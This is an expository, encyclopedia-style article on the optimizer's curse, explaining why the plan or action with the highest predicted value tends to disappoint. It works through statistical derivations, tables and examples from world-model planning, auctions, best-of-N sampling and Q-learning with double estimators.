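# The optimizer's curse in selecting plans by predicted return

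## Why the plan with the highest predicted return tends to disappoint

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate, because it was chosen for that estimate. It arises whenever a decision maker estimates the value of several options with some error and picks the highest, whether the options are investment projects or movements of a robot arm. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and attributed the disappointment to the selection itself, which causes it even when the estimates are unbiased.

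The effect matters in artificial intelligence because many systems choose actions by scoring candidate plans with a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of actions, and then executing the plan with the highest score. On average, that plan's actual return is lower than its score.

### Planning with a world model

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) describes most world models as having two parts, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder compresses an observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called a latent state. The predictor computes the next state from that state and an action. Feeding each predicted state back into the predictor with the next action produces a rollout, which is a forecast for a whole sequence of actions.

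A plan is a sequence of actions or a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation) that a planner can score and execute. Each step of a plan earns a reward, a number that measures how well the step serves the task, and the return is the sum of these rewards. The predicted return is the return that the model forecasts, and the achieved return is the plan's average return when the system executes it in the real environment.

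The planner starts from the current state and proposes a set of candidate plans. It simulates each one with the model, adds up the predicted rewards, and executes the plan with the highest sum. Many planners execute only the first action and then plan again from the resulting state, a scheme usually called model-predictive control (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Replanning limits how long a system follows a bad plan, but the planner selects each new plan in the same way. Planners that work from images often have no reward, so they choose the plan whose predicted outcome is closest to an image of the goal. Because a lower score is better here, the curse is reversed, and the winning plan's predicted distance from the goal tends to be too small.

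Planners differ mainly in how they propose candidate plans. The simplest method is random shooting, which *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines as sampling plans and keeping the one with the highest predicted score. This can be enough for short plans with few possible actions, but random samples cover too little of a larger space of plans.

The cross-entropy method (CEM) refines shooting over several rounds. In each round, the planner samples a batch of plans, keeps the few with the best scores (the "elites"), and fits its sampling distribution to them. It usually returns the mean of the last set of elites.

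Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) makes many noisy copies of one nominal plan and scores them. It then replaces the nominal plan with a weighted average of the copies, where a copy's weight grows exponentially with its predicted return. *WestWorld* (2026) uses MPPI to control simulated walking robots. At each step, the robot executes the first action of the averaged plan, and then the procedure repeats.

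*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a CEM planner that scores 9,000 candidates, in 30 rounds of 300 samples, for every plan it executes. CEM and MPPI select more softly than random shooting because they return an average of good candidates instead of the single top scorer. Both still move towards whatever the model scores well, and a plan can score well because it is good or because the model overestimates its return.

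### How unbiased estimates produce a biased winner

An estimate is unbiased if its errors average out to zero. A world model's error for a fixed plan is unbiased if, over many retrainings on fresh data of the same kind, the plan's predicted returns average out to its achieved return. For n options with true values μ₁, …, μₙ and estimates V₁, …, Vₙ, Smith and Winkler state the condition as E[Vᵢ | μ₁, …, μₙ] = μᵢ for every option i. In practice, world models also make systematic errors, which recur with every retraining, but the curse occurs even without them.

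*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints Smith and Winkler's simplest example, in which three options are each worth zero. The decision maker does not know this and has one estimate of each, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. Any single estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, even though the option it belongs to is worth zero.

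The average overestimate grows in proportion to the size of the model's errors. If three plans would each earn 100 and the errors have a standard deviation of 10, the winning plan's predicted return averages 108.5, but the plan earns 100. Most winning predictions are too high, so the average isn't the result of a few extreme errors. The winning prediction is too low only if all three predictions are, which happens one time in eight.

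A small example shows where the bias comes from. Suppose two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, there are four equally likely cases: both estimates are high, only the first is high, only the second is high, or both are low. The higher estimate is one unit too high in three cases and one unit too low in the fourth, so it is half a unit too high on average. When one estimate is high and the other is low, a decision maker who picks the option with the higher estimate discards the low error that would have cancelled the high one.

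Now suppose that the two errors always go in the same direction, because both estimates rest on one uncertain quantity. Smith and Winkler give the example of a set of proposals for developing one oil field, all of which depend on the same guess about how much oil is there. The winning estimate is then too high half the time and too low half the time, and it is right on average. Shared error doesn't affect which plan is selected, so the curse comes from candidate-specific error, the part that differs between plans.

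Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, explains the same effect from the viewpoint of someone who has just received a high estimate. The high estimate should make it seem more likely both that the option is unusually good and that the error was positive. Positive and negative errors were equally likely before the measurement, but positive errors are more common among above-average measurements. A second, independent measurement of the same option would therefore probably be lower. The estimates are unbiased for an option named in advance, but not for one picked after looking at the scores.

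### From oil leases to decision analysis

The idea first became widely known through auctions. In 1971 three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, E. C. Capen, R. V. Clapp and W. M. Campbell, tried to explain why drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico had returned so little to the companies that won them. Thaler (1988) retells their argument in *The Winner's Curse*. Several companies estimate the value of one tract, and their estimates are right on average. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner is usually a company that has overvalued the tract. Thaler distinguishes two forms of this winner's curse. In one, the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money. In the other, the tract is worth less than the winner estimated, so the winner is disappointed even if it makes a profit. The second form is closer to the optimizer's curse. The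 statistics are much the same, although the estimates in an auction come from rival bidders valuing one object, while a planner compares its own estimates of different plans.

The evidence from the oil leases is mixed. One analysis that Thaler cites found an average loss on 1,223 Gulf leases, and another, using different assumptions about discount rates and oil prices, found profits. A classroom experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson is easier to interpret. They auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the winners still overpaid, bidding $10.01 on average, because each jar went to the highest bidder.

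In 1974, Keith Brown considered a single decision maker instead of rival bidders, namely a firm that chooses among capital investment projects. If the firm evaluates many projects and adopts a few, the adopted ones tend to earn less than projected, even when the projections are unbiased across the whole set. The firm never adopts the projects with unluckily low projections, so their returns are not recorded.

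In 1984 J. R. Harrison and J. G. March generalised the point under the name "postdecision surprise", meaning the difference between a decision's result and what the decision maker expected. They showed that this surprise tends to be unpleasant when uncertainty is great or there are many alternatives. Thaler gives the example of a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates it interviews, the better its hire will be, but the more likely that person is to fall short of the department's expectations.

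Smith and Winkler brought this reasoning to decision analysis in 2006 and named the effect the optimizer's curse. A statistical paper on decision trees by Erwann Rogard, Andrew Gelman and Hao Lu independently made much the same point a year later. By November 2026, researchers studying visual world models had adopted the term. Jia and colleagues use it to explain why planners pick candidates that look better than they are, as do Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*

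### An inflated report and a worse choice

Selecting plans by noisy estimates of their return can do harm in two ways. The chosen plan's predicted return can be higher than the return it achieves, which misleads anyone who budgets on the prediction or compares it with an alternative valued in some other way. The planner can also pass over a plan that would have earned more.

Only the first harm occurs in the three-option example. The winning estimate is 0.85 too high, but all three options are worth zero, so no choice could have been better or worse. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) makes the more general point that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of value and does not mean that the optimizer decides badly. When all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options beforehand, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, even though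 its estimate is too high.

Once the options differ in value, both harms can appear together. Smith and Winkler spaced the three true values at −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and kept the standard deviation of the estimates at one. The table gives the expected disappointment, which is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, on average, and the probability of choosing the best option. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), because the original paper understated the disappointments. The last column, calculated from the same set-up, gives the average true value lost by not always choosing the best option.

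| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best option | Average value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

Disappointment is greatest when the options are equal and shrinks steadily as they separate. The value lost instead starts at zero, because mistakes between equal options lose nothing, rises to about a third of a standard deviation when Δ is a little under one, and falls again as mistakes become rare. A large gap between predicted and achieved return is therefore weak evidence that the planner chose badly. The top row most resembles the end of a CEM search. Lu and colleagues point out that the planner's final candidates concentrate where the best ones are nearly tied, which is where the winner's score depends most on luck.

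If a model overstates every candidate's return by the same ten points, the reported return is ten points too high, but the choice does not change. This shared error is ordinary bias, not the optimizer's curse, but both affect the reported figure. Shared error can also be a large part of a model's total error. In the models that Lu and colleagues tested before further training, a constant common to all the candidates in a given situation accounted for between 35 and 83 per cent of the variance in cost error.

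When some estimates are noisier than others, a worse choice is more likely. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is correctly labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die and range from 36 to 60. Someone who takes the box marked 60 gets 45 coins, which is 15 fewer than the label shows and 5 fewer than the first box holds. A chooser who knew how noisy each label was could have avoided the mistake, and some corrections for the curse rely on that knowledge. In Smith and Winkler's example, the noise is equal, so knowing how noisy the estimates are would not improve the choice, and choosing better would require better estimates.

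Jia and colleagues found both harms in a simulated task where a robot arm has to open a door. The world model scored the planner's chosen action better than a known solution and predicted that the action would open the door. When the researchers executed it, the door opened only halfway.

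## Calculating how much the predicted return is inflated

The inflation in the winning plan's predicted return depends mainly on how noisy the predictions are, how many plans the planner compares and how much the plans' true returns differ. If the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, a short formula gives the average inflation.

Plan i has predicted return Vᵢ and achieved return μᵢ, so its prediction error is εᵢ = Vᵢ − μᵢ. The predictions are unbiased, so each εᵢ averages zero. Let b be the plan with the highest achieved return, and let w, the winner, be the plan with the highest predicted return.

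### Two inequalities

On average, the highest prediction is at least as large as the best plan's achieved return, or E[V_w] ≥ μ_b. This is because the winner has the highest prediction, so V_w is never below V_b, and V_b averages μ_b because the predictions are unbiased. The result is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function (here the maximum) is at least the function applied to the averages. The gap E[V_w] − μ_b is the bias of the maximum.

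The expected disappointment is at least as large. No plan achieves more than the best one, so μ_w ≤ μ_b, and measuring the gap from μ_w instead of μ_b can only widen it. Ben-Haim puts the whole argument in one line:

V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The last term averages zero, so the other two average zero or more. The proof requires only that the predictions are unbiased and that the set of candidates was complete before scoring began. It does not require normal errors, independent errors or equal noise.

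The two gaps differ by μ_b − μ_w, the value lost by not choosing the best plan, which decision theorists call regret. On average:

expected disappointment = bias of the maximum + value lost

In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) derive this identity for companies that test several versions of a product and deploy the one with the best result. They call the bias of the maximum the "global" winner's curse and the expected disappointment the "selective" winner's curse. Someone who budgets on the chosen plan needs the selective figure, while the global figure matters to someone who uses the winning prediction to estimate the best return available.

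The bias of the maximum is never negative, so the average value lost is never more than the expected disappointment. A small expected disappointment therefore guarantees a small average loss, but the reverse does not hold. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the expected disappointment is zero only if the planner is certain to pick the best plan.

The disappointment in any one decision is ε_w, the winner's own error, so it cannot exceed the largest error among the candidates. It reaches this limit when the plans are tied, meaning that they all have the same achieved return, because the plan with the largest error then wins.

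### Tied plans with independent errors

Suppose that n tied plans have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The expected disappointment is then

σ · m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. All n draws fall below x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and averaging x over that density gives m(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx, where φ is the standard normal density.

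The integral has a closed form only up to n = 5, but a few lines of code can evaluate it for larger n. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) includes code for this and tabulates the expected distance between the highest and lowest draws, which by symmetry is twice m(n). The first four values of m(n) below are half of those distances. The value for 1,000 plans comes from Grossmann's *Distribution of the maximum of random variables* (2022). The last column is a well-known upper bound.

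| Number of plans n | m(n) | √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

If 100 plans would each earn 100 and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10, the winner's predicted return averages 125.1. Going from 100 plans to 1,000 adds only 7.3 points, while doubling the standard deviation doubles the inflation. The inflation in any one decision varies around the average. Grossmann calculates that the maximum of 1,000 draws lies between 2.68 and 4.05 standard deviations above the mean in 95 per cent of cases, so with a standard deviation of 10 the winner's inflation is usually between 27 and 41 points.

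The proof of the upper bound also uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that e^(t·m(n)) is at most the average of e^(t·max) for any positive t. The exponential of the maximum is one of the n exponentials e^(tZᵢ), so it is less than their sum, which averages n·e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives m(n) ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2. The right-hand side has its minimum, √(2 ln n), at t = √(2 ln n). The lecture notes *Gaussian Extreme Values* (2024) derive the bound this way for independent draws. The proof does not require independence, and the lecture notes *Gaussian Analysis* (2025) state the bound for correlated variables as well. For normal errors with standard deviations no greater than σ, the expected disappointment over a fixed set of n plans is therefore at most σ√(2 ln n), however the errors are correlated and however much the plans differ.

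The bound is a poor estimate. It is 21 per cent too high for 100 plans, and DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, show that it is still about 6 per cent too high for a billion. They recommend not using the approximation unless n is "fantastically large". They replace it with the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.5615/n, which a spreadsheet can calculate. For 10,000 draws this gives 3.86, while the exact value is 3.85 and the bound is 4.29.

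### Plans that differ in value

Candidate plans usually differ in what they would achieve, so their predicted returns differ partly because of real differences and partly because of errors. Suppose the achieved returns are normally distributed with mean M and standard deviation τ, and the errors are independent of them. Liu and Chamberlain (2019) analyse this model in *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* for companies choosing among proposed changes to a product. The calculation has three steps.

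1. Each predicted return is a true value plus an error, so the predictions have standard deviation √(σ² + τ²). The highest of n predictions averages M + √(σ² + τ²) · m(n).
2. A plan with predicted return y has an expected achieved return of M + (y − M) · τ²/(σ² + τ²). The fraction is the share of the variance in the predictions that comes from real differences between plans. Applied to the winner, it gives an average achieved return of M + τ² · m(n)/√(σ² + τ²).
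3. Subtracting the achieved return from the predicted return leaves the expected disappointment:

σ² · m(n)/√(σ² + τ²)

Setting τ to zero recovers σ · m(n). As τ grows, the disappointment shrinks towards zero, because real differences decide more of the choices.

If 100 plans have achieved returns that average 100, and τ = σ = 10, the predictions have a standard deviation of 14.1. The plan with the highest prediction is then predicted to earn 100 + 14.1 × 2.51, or about 135.5, but it achieves about 117.7, so the expected disappointment is 17.7. The best of the 100 plans would achieve 100 + 10 × 2.51, or about 125.1. The highest prediction exceeds the best plan's return by 10.4 points, and choosing the wrong plan loses another 7.3. These differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

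Planning is still useful here despite the curse. The winner earns 17.7 points more than an average plan, half of the 35.5 points that the model predicted. The fraction is half because noise accounts for half of the variance in the predictions. For a winner with a predicted return of exactly 135.5, the achieved return has a mean of 117.7 and a standard deviation of 7.1, and it reaches 135.5 less than one time in a hundred.

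The next table varies the example. M is 100 and τ is 10 throughout.

| Plans n | Noise σ | Winner's predicted return | Winner's achieved return | Expected disappointment | Best plan's achieved return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 121.8 | 110.9 | 10.9 | 115.4 |
| 100 | 5 | 128.0 | 122.4 | 5.6 | 125.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 135.5 | 117.7 | 17.7 | 125.1 |
| 100 | 20 | 156.1 | 111.2 | 44.9 | 125.1 |
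| 1,000 | 10 | 145.8 | 122.9 | 22.9 | 132.4 |

Halving the noise from 10 to 5 cuts the disappointment by more than two thirds and raises the achieved return by 4.7 points, but it also lowers the winning prediction from 135.5 to 128.0. Liu and Chamberlain warn that better estimates make the winner look worse even though the choice is better. A rise in the planner's top score after a change to the world model is therefore not evidence of better planning.

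Comparing more plans increases both the disappointment and, in this model, the achieved return. Going from 100 plans to 1,000 adds 5.2 points to each. Someone who cares only about the achieved return should keep searching as long as it takes little computation.

Applying the formula to a real set of candidates requires σ and the spread of the predictions, √(σ² + τ²). The spread is the standard deviation of the scores, which the planner already has. The noise σ is harder to find, because the planner can't tell from one set of scores how much of their spread is error. One way to estimate σ is to train several models on fresh data and measure how much their predictions for the same plan differ. This method misses any systematic error that all the models share.

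### What makes the inflation larger or smaller

With two plans whose errors are jointly normal, the expected disappointment is θ · φ(d/θ), where d is the difference between the plans' true returns, θ is the standard deviation of the difference between their errors, and φ is the standard normal density. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10, θ is 14.1. The expected disappointment is then 5.6 if the plans are tied, 4.4 if they differ by 10, and 2.1 if they differ by 20. Error shared by both plans doesn't affect θ because it cancels when one error is subtracted from the other.

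No general formula exists for larger sets with arbitrary means and variances. *A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum* extends the exact result to three independent normal variables. For more than three, one has to calculate the expected maximum by simulation or numerical integration.

The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart (see the table in the previous section). At a spacing of 1, Smith and Winkler's corrected figure for the disappointment is 0.54. The original 2006 paper printed 0.22, and reprints of it still circulate.

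Smith and Winkler say only that their simulation model had an error, but the simulation probably compared the winning estimate with the value of the best option instead of the chosen one. By the identity above, that comparison gives the bias of the maximum, which is the expected disappointment minus the average value lost. At a spacing of 1, this is 0.54 − 0.32 = 0.22, which matches the wrong figure and understates the disappointment by more than half. The same subtraction reproduces the old figures at spacings of 0.4 and 2.

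**Correlated errors.** Suppose that every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, between zero and one. Each error can then be written as σ(√ρ · Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) · Zᵢ), where Z₀ is common to all the plans and the Zᵢ are independent, a decomposition that appears in *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026). The common term averages zero and does not affect which plan wins, so the expected disappointment for tied plans is

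σ · √(1 − ρ) · m(n)

*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows more generally how to derive the correlated case from the independent one. The result also covers slightly negative correlations, which make the disappointment larger.

For 100 tied plans with σ = 10, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the inflation from 25.1 to 17.7, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 7.9. Correlation reduces the inflation by a larger proportion when the plans differ in value, because it shrinks the noise but not the real differences. The formula for differing plans then uses (1 − ρ)σ² in place of σ². In the example with 100 differing plans, the inflation falls from 17.7 to 10.2 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 2.4 at 0.9.

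Some real plans are more closely correlated than others, since a model tends to make similar errors about similar plans. *Non-Asymptotic Theory of Random Matrices* (Vershynin and Herman, 2007) gives a suitable form of Slepian's inequality, which compares two sets of normal errors with mean zero. If the difference between every pair of errors varies less in one set than in the other, that set has the smaller expected maximum. Near-duplicate plans therefore produce less inflation than the same number of distinct plans would. In the extreme case, if 100 tied plans are ten copies each of ten distinct plans, the inflation is 1.54σ, the figure for ten plans, instead of 2.51σ, the figure for 100.

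**Unequal noise.** A plan with a noisy prediction is more likely to get an extreme score, so the planner favours the plans the model is least certain about. Suppose the achieved returns of 100 plans again average 100 with τ = 10, but 50 plans have noise of 5 and the other 50 have noise of 20. The top-scoring plan in the noisy half has an average prediction of 150.3 and achieves 110.1 on average. The top-scoring plan in the precise half has an average prediction of only 125.1 but achieves 120.1. The planner nearly always picks the noisy plan, so it loses about 10 points of real return, and the disappointment is about 40.

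*Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) proves that when the noise differs between options, always choosing the highest observed value can be worse than the best possible rule by an arbitrarily large factor, even if all the noise is unbiased. The paper's proposed rule subtracts an offset from each observed value based on how noisy it is. Shrinkage, covered in a later section, also discounts noisy predictions before comparing them.

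Extreme errors are very rare under a normal distribution, so m(n) grows slowly. They are more common under a heavy-tailed distribution. DasGupta and colleagues also analyze the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The median of the largest of n Cauchy draws grows in proportion to n, from about 46 for 100 draws to about 459 for 1,000.

When prediction errors have heavy tails, considering more plans can also lower the return of the plan chosen. Suppose that, in the example with τ = σ = 10, each prediction also has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a freak overestimate, which varies widely but is thousands of points in size. Lowering every prediction by the same amount would keep the predictions unbiased without changing the choice. With 10 plans, a freak error occurs in about one decision in ten, and the chosen plan's return averages 109.8. With 100 plans, one occurs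 in 63 per cent of decisions, and the average falls to 106.5. With 1,000 plans, a freak error almost always determines the choice, and the average is about 100, no more than for a plan picked at random.

Two theoretical papers reach compatible conclusions about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the effect is weak when the gap between the measure and the goal is normally distributed, because their correlation falls towards zero very slowly as the measure is maximised. When the gap follows a power law, the correlation can become negative. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that selecting for ever higher scores raises the expected true value without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true values, and the true values have no upper bound.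 Heavy-tailed true values are less of a concern than heavy-tailed errors, because they make it more likely that an extreme score reflects a high true value.

Best-of-N sampling provides evidence that real scorers can perform badly. In this method, a language model writes N answers to a question, a separate reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent.

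Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to answers that are unlike those the reward model was trained on and that score well for superficial reasons. These errors differ from independent heavy-tailed noise because they are concentrated in a particular kind of candidate and might well recur after retraining. The practical lesson is similar, though. Under the formula for independent normal errors, the achieved return always rises with the number of candidates, so the formula does not apply if the return falls as the search grows.

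### Why the formula does not fit the cross-entropy method

All of these calculations treat the candidates as fixed before the model scores any of them. But in the cross-entropy method, the planner uses each round's scores to choose where to sample next. The planner in *LeWorldModel* (2026), for example, runs 30 rounds of 300 samples, so the model's scoring errors in earlier rounds affect the choice of all but the first 300 of its 9,000 candidates.

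*World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst, 2026) explains how errors accumulate across batches. If the model overestimates the return of a group of similar plans, several of them enter the elite set. CEM then draws the next batch from plans near them, where the model is likely to make the same mistake, and good plans elsewhere become less likely to appear.

They tested this on two simulated walking and running robots, Walker and Cheetah, with a planner that ran four rounds of 256 candidates. In one version of the search, they replaced the first elite set with the 32 plans that did best when the simulator executed all 256. Later selections used the model's scores as usual. This change lowered the real cost of the final plan in all 12 combinations of task and training run, by an average of 0.33 on Walker and 0.77 on Cheetah, in units of the distance between the 10th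 and 90th percentiles of real cost in the first batch. A planner cannot use this method in operation, since it would have to execute every candidate first, but the experiment isolates the effect of early scoring errors on the final choice.

The factor √(1 − ρ) underestimates the inflation in the last batch of a CEM search. The candidates in that batch are nearly tied, and they are also so similar that their errors are highly correlated, which makes the factor small. But the factor gives the right inflation only if the candidates' common error averages zero, and the search selected this neighbourhood partly because its common error was favourable.

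The 100-plan example shows how far off the calculation can be. Suppose the planner takes the winner of the first batch, with a predicted return of 135.5 and an achieved return of 117.7, and generates 100 close variations of it. Each variation has the same achieved return and the same error of 17.7, plus a small independent error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest predicted return among them is 135.5 + 2 × 2.51, or about 140.5, but that plan still achieves 117.7, so the disappointment is about 22.7. Applying σ · m(n) to the second batch alone gives 5.0, and treating all the candidates as 200 independent plans with σ = τ = 10 gives 19.4. Both estimates are too low.

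The independent-draw formula can also overestimate the inflation. For n = 9,000, m(n) is about 3.8, but many of those candidates are near-duplicates, and the errors may be much smaller in a search that stays close to well-understood plans than in a random sample. Returning the mean of the last distribution, as the *LeWorldModel* planner does, averages out some of the error specific to individual candidates, but not the error that similar plans share.

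Planners that improve a plan by following the model's gradients have the same problem. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) splits the direction of each update into two parts, one that improves the real outcome and one that increases the model's optimism, the amount by which the predicted outcome is better than the real one. The planner follows the sum and cannot distinguish the two parts. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, optimism averaged 1.9 for action sequences taken from recorded data and 17.4 for the results of a long gradient search, and the model ranked those search results no better than chance. The errors of searched candidates no longer average zero, so no choice of n and σ in the formula can replace executing the chosen plans and measuring the gap between predicted and real returns.

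## Overestimation in Q-learning and the double estimator

Q-learning learns to act from experience without a world model. Each update takes the highest of several noisy estimates, so the optimizer's curse distorts the estimates during training as well as the final choice between them. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) treat the "maximization bias" of Q-learning and the optimizer's curse as the same effect. Many planners score plans partly with values learned this way, so they inherit the bias.

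### The maximum in the training target

The action value Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Q-learning usually discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below one. An agent that knew the true action values could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

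Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these values step by step. The agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. It then moves its estimate some way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the move, and the target is r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). In reinforcement learning, bootstrapping means using one estimate to train another.

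The target should contain the value of the best action in s′, but it contains the highest estimate. The target is therefore too high on average by γ times the bias of the maximum, even when each estimate in s′ is unbiased.

### How the error spreads backwards

If a planner selects a plan only once, it executes the plan and gets a lower return than the model predicted, but the inflated prediction has no further effect. In Q-learning, the inflated value becomes part of the training target for the preceding state. Taking the maximum over actions in that state adds more inflation, and the combined error passes into the targets for earlier states.

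Consider a chain of four states with three actions each. Every action gives zero reward and leads to the next state, except in the last state, where it ends the episode, so all the true values are zero. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and each learned action value differs from its target by an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation one. In the last state the targets are correct, and the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. The targets in the third state are 0.9 times that maximum, or 0.76 on average, and taking the highest of three estimates adds another 0.85.

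| State | Average target | Average of the highest estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (last) | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Third | 0.76 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Second | 1.45 | 2.29 | 0 |
| First | 2.06 | 2.91 | 0 |

Discounting keeps the total overestimation finite. As the chain gets longer, the total approaches 0.85/(1 − γ), which is 8.5 here and 85 if γ is 0.99. The overestimation depends on taking the maximum. If the agent always took the first action and used that action's value in its targets, errors would still pass back to earlier states, but they would average zero in every state.

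The inherited inflation is the same for all three actions in a state, so it does not affect the choice among them. It does harm when the agent chooses between options with different amounts of inflation. Suppose the agent first has to choose between a certain reward of 1, which ends the episode, and entering the chain. Entering is worth nothing, but its target averages 0.9 × 2.91, or 2.62, so the agent usually enters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) identify this as the main danger of combining overestimation with bootstrapping, because it spreads wrong information about which states are better than others.

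*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) tests Q-learning on a simulated game of roulette in which inflated values feed back into later updates. The player could place one of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of 5.3 cents, or walk away with $0. Every bet returned the player to the same state, so its target included the highest estimate among all the bets. After 100,000 rounds in which every action received an update, Q-learning valued each bet between $22.63 and $22.67. This narrow range shows that the inflation affected all the bets almost equally, rather than coming from a few unlucky estimates. The value of walking away, which was the best choice, was not inflated in this way.

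In theory, Q-learning's estimates converge to the true values if it stores a separate value for every state-action pair, tries each pair infinitely often and reduces its learning rate suitably. The roulette results show that this can take longer than any practical training run. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, analysed positive and negative errors separately and obtained a tighter bound for the negative ones, which is consistent with the idea that the maximum amplifies positive errors. These are upper bounds, so an individual run may not follow this pattern.

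### How large the overestimate is

Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz first analysed the problem in 1993. They assumed that the errors in the estimates are independent and uniformly distributed between −ε and ε. With n actions in the next state, they found that the target is too high by up to

γ · ε · (n − 1)/(n + 1)

The formula follows from the spacing of the n errors, which divide an interval of length 2ε into n + 1 gaps of equal average length. The highest error lies one gap below the top, so its average is ε − 2ε/(n + 1), or ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). The overestimate is γ times this, which is a third of γε with two actions and 0.82γε with ten. These figures apply when all the actions have the same true value, and the overestimate is smaller when they differ. Adding actions can never push it above γε, because uniform errors, unlike normal errors, cannot exceed ε.

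Van Hasselt and colleagues added a lower bound on the overestimation that requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed. Suppose that all n actions in a state have the same true value, and that the errors in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of C. The highest estimate is then too high by at least √(C/(n − 1)). For example, with four actions and errors of +1, +1, +1 and −3, C is 3 and the bound is exactly 1. The bound holds in every such case, not just on average, and allows any dependence between the errors. It falls as n rises because the extreme case, with one very low estimate and all the others slightly high, becomes more lopsided, although overestimation itself typically grows with the number of actions.

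Overestimation does not require random rewards either. Van Hasselt and colleagues gave ten actions the same true value function and fitted a polynomial to error-free samples of each action's values, leaving out different points for each action. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true function almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial, which passed through all its sample points, made larger errors between them and increased the overestimate.

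### The double estimator

The bias arises because the same estimate is used both to choose an option and to value it. A double estimator uses separate estimates for the two steps. For each option i with true value μᵢ, it needs two unbiased estimates, Aᵢ and Bᵢ, with the B estimates independent of the A estimates. It picks the option w with the highest A estimate and reports B_w as the estimate of μ_w.

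The proof that this works has three steps.

1. Suppose that option i wins. This depends only on the A estimates, which carry no information about the error in Bᵢ, so Bᵢ still averages μᵢ. In symbols, E[B_w | w = i] = μᵢ.
2. Averaging over all the possible winners gives E[B_w] = Σ P(w = i) · μᵢ, which is the average true value of the chosen option. The B estimate is therefore unbiased for the option chosen.
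3. A weighted average of true values cannot exceed the highest of them, so E[B_w] is at most the value of the best option, μ_b. The two are equal only if the A estimates always pick a best option.

Van Hasselt proved this result in 2010 and described the double estimator as underestimating. In the earlier example with 100 plans, the winner achieves 117.7 on average, while the best of the 100 would achieve 125.1. A second, independent set of predictions would value the winner at 117.7 on average, which is correct for that plan and too low only as an estimate of what the best plan would earn. The shortfall of 7.3 is the average value lost by choosing the wrong plan. Someone budgeting for the chosen plan can ignore this shortfall, but it matters in Q-learning because the target is supposed to contain the value of the best action.

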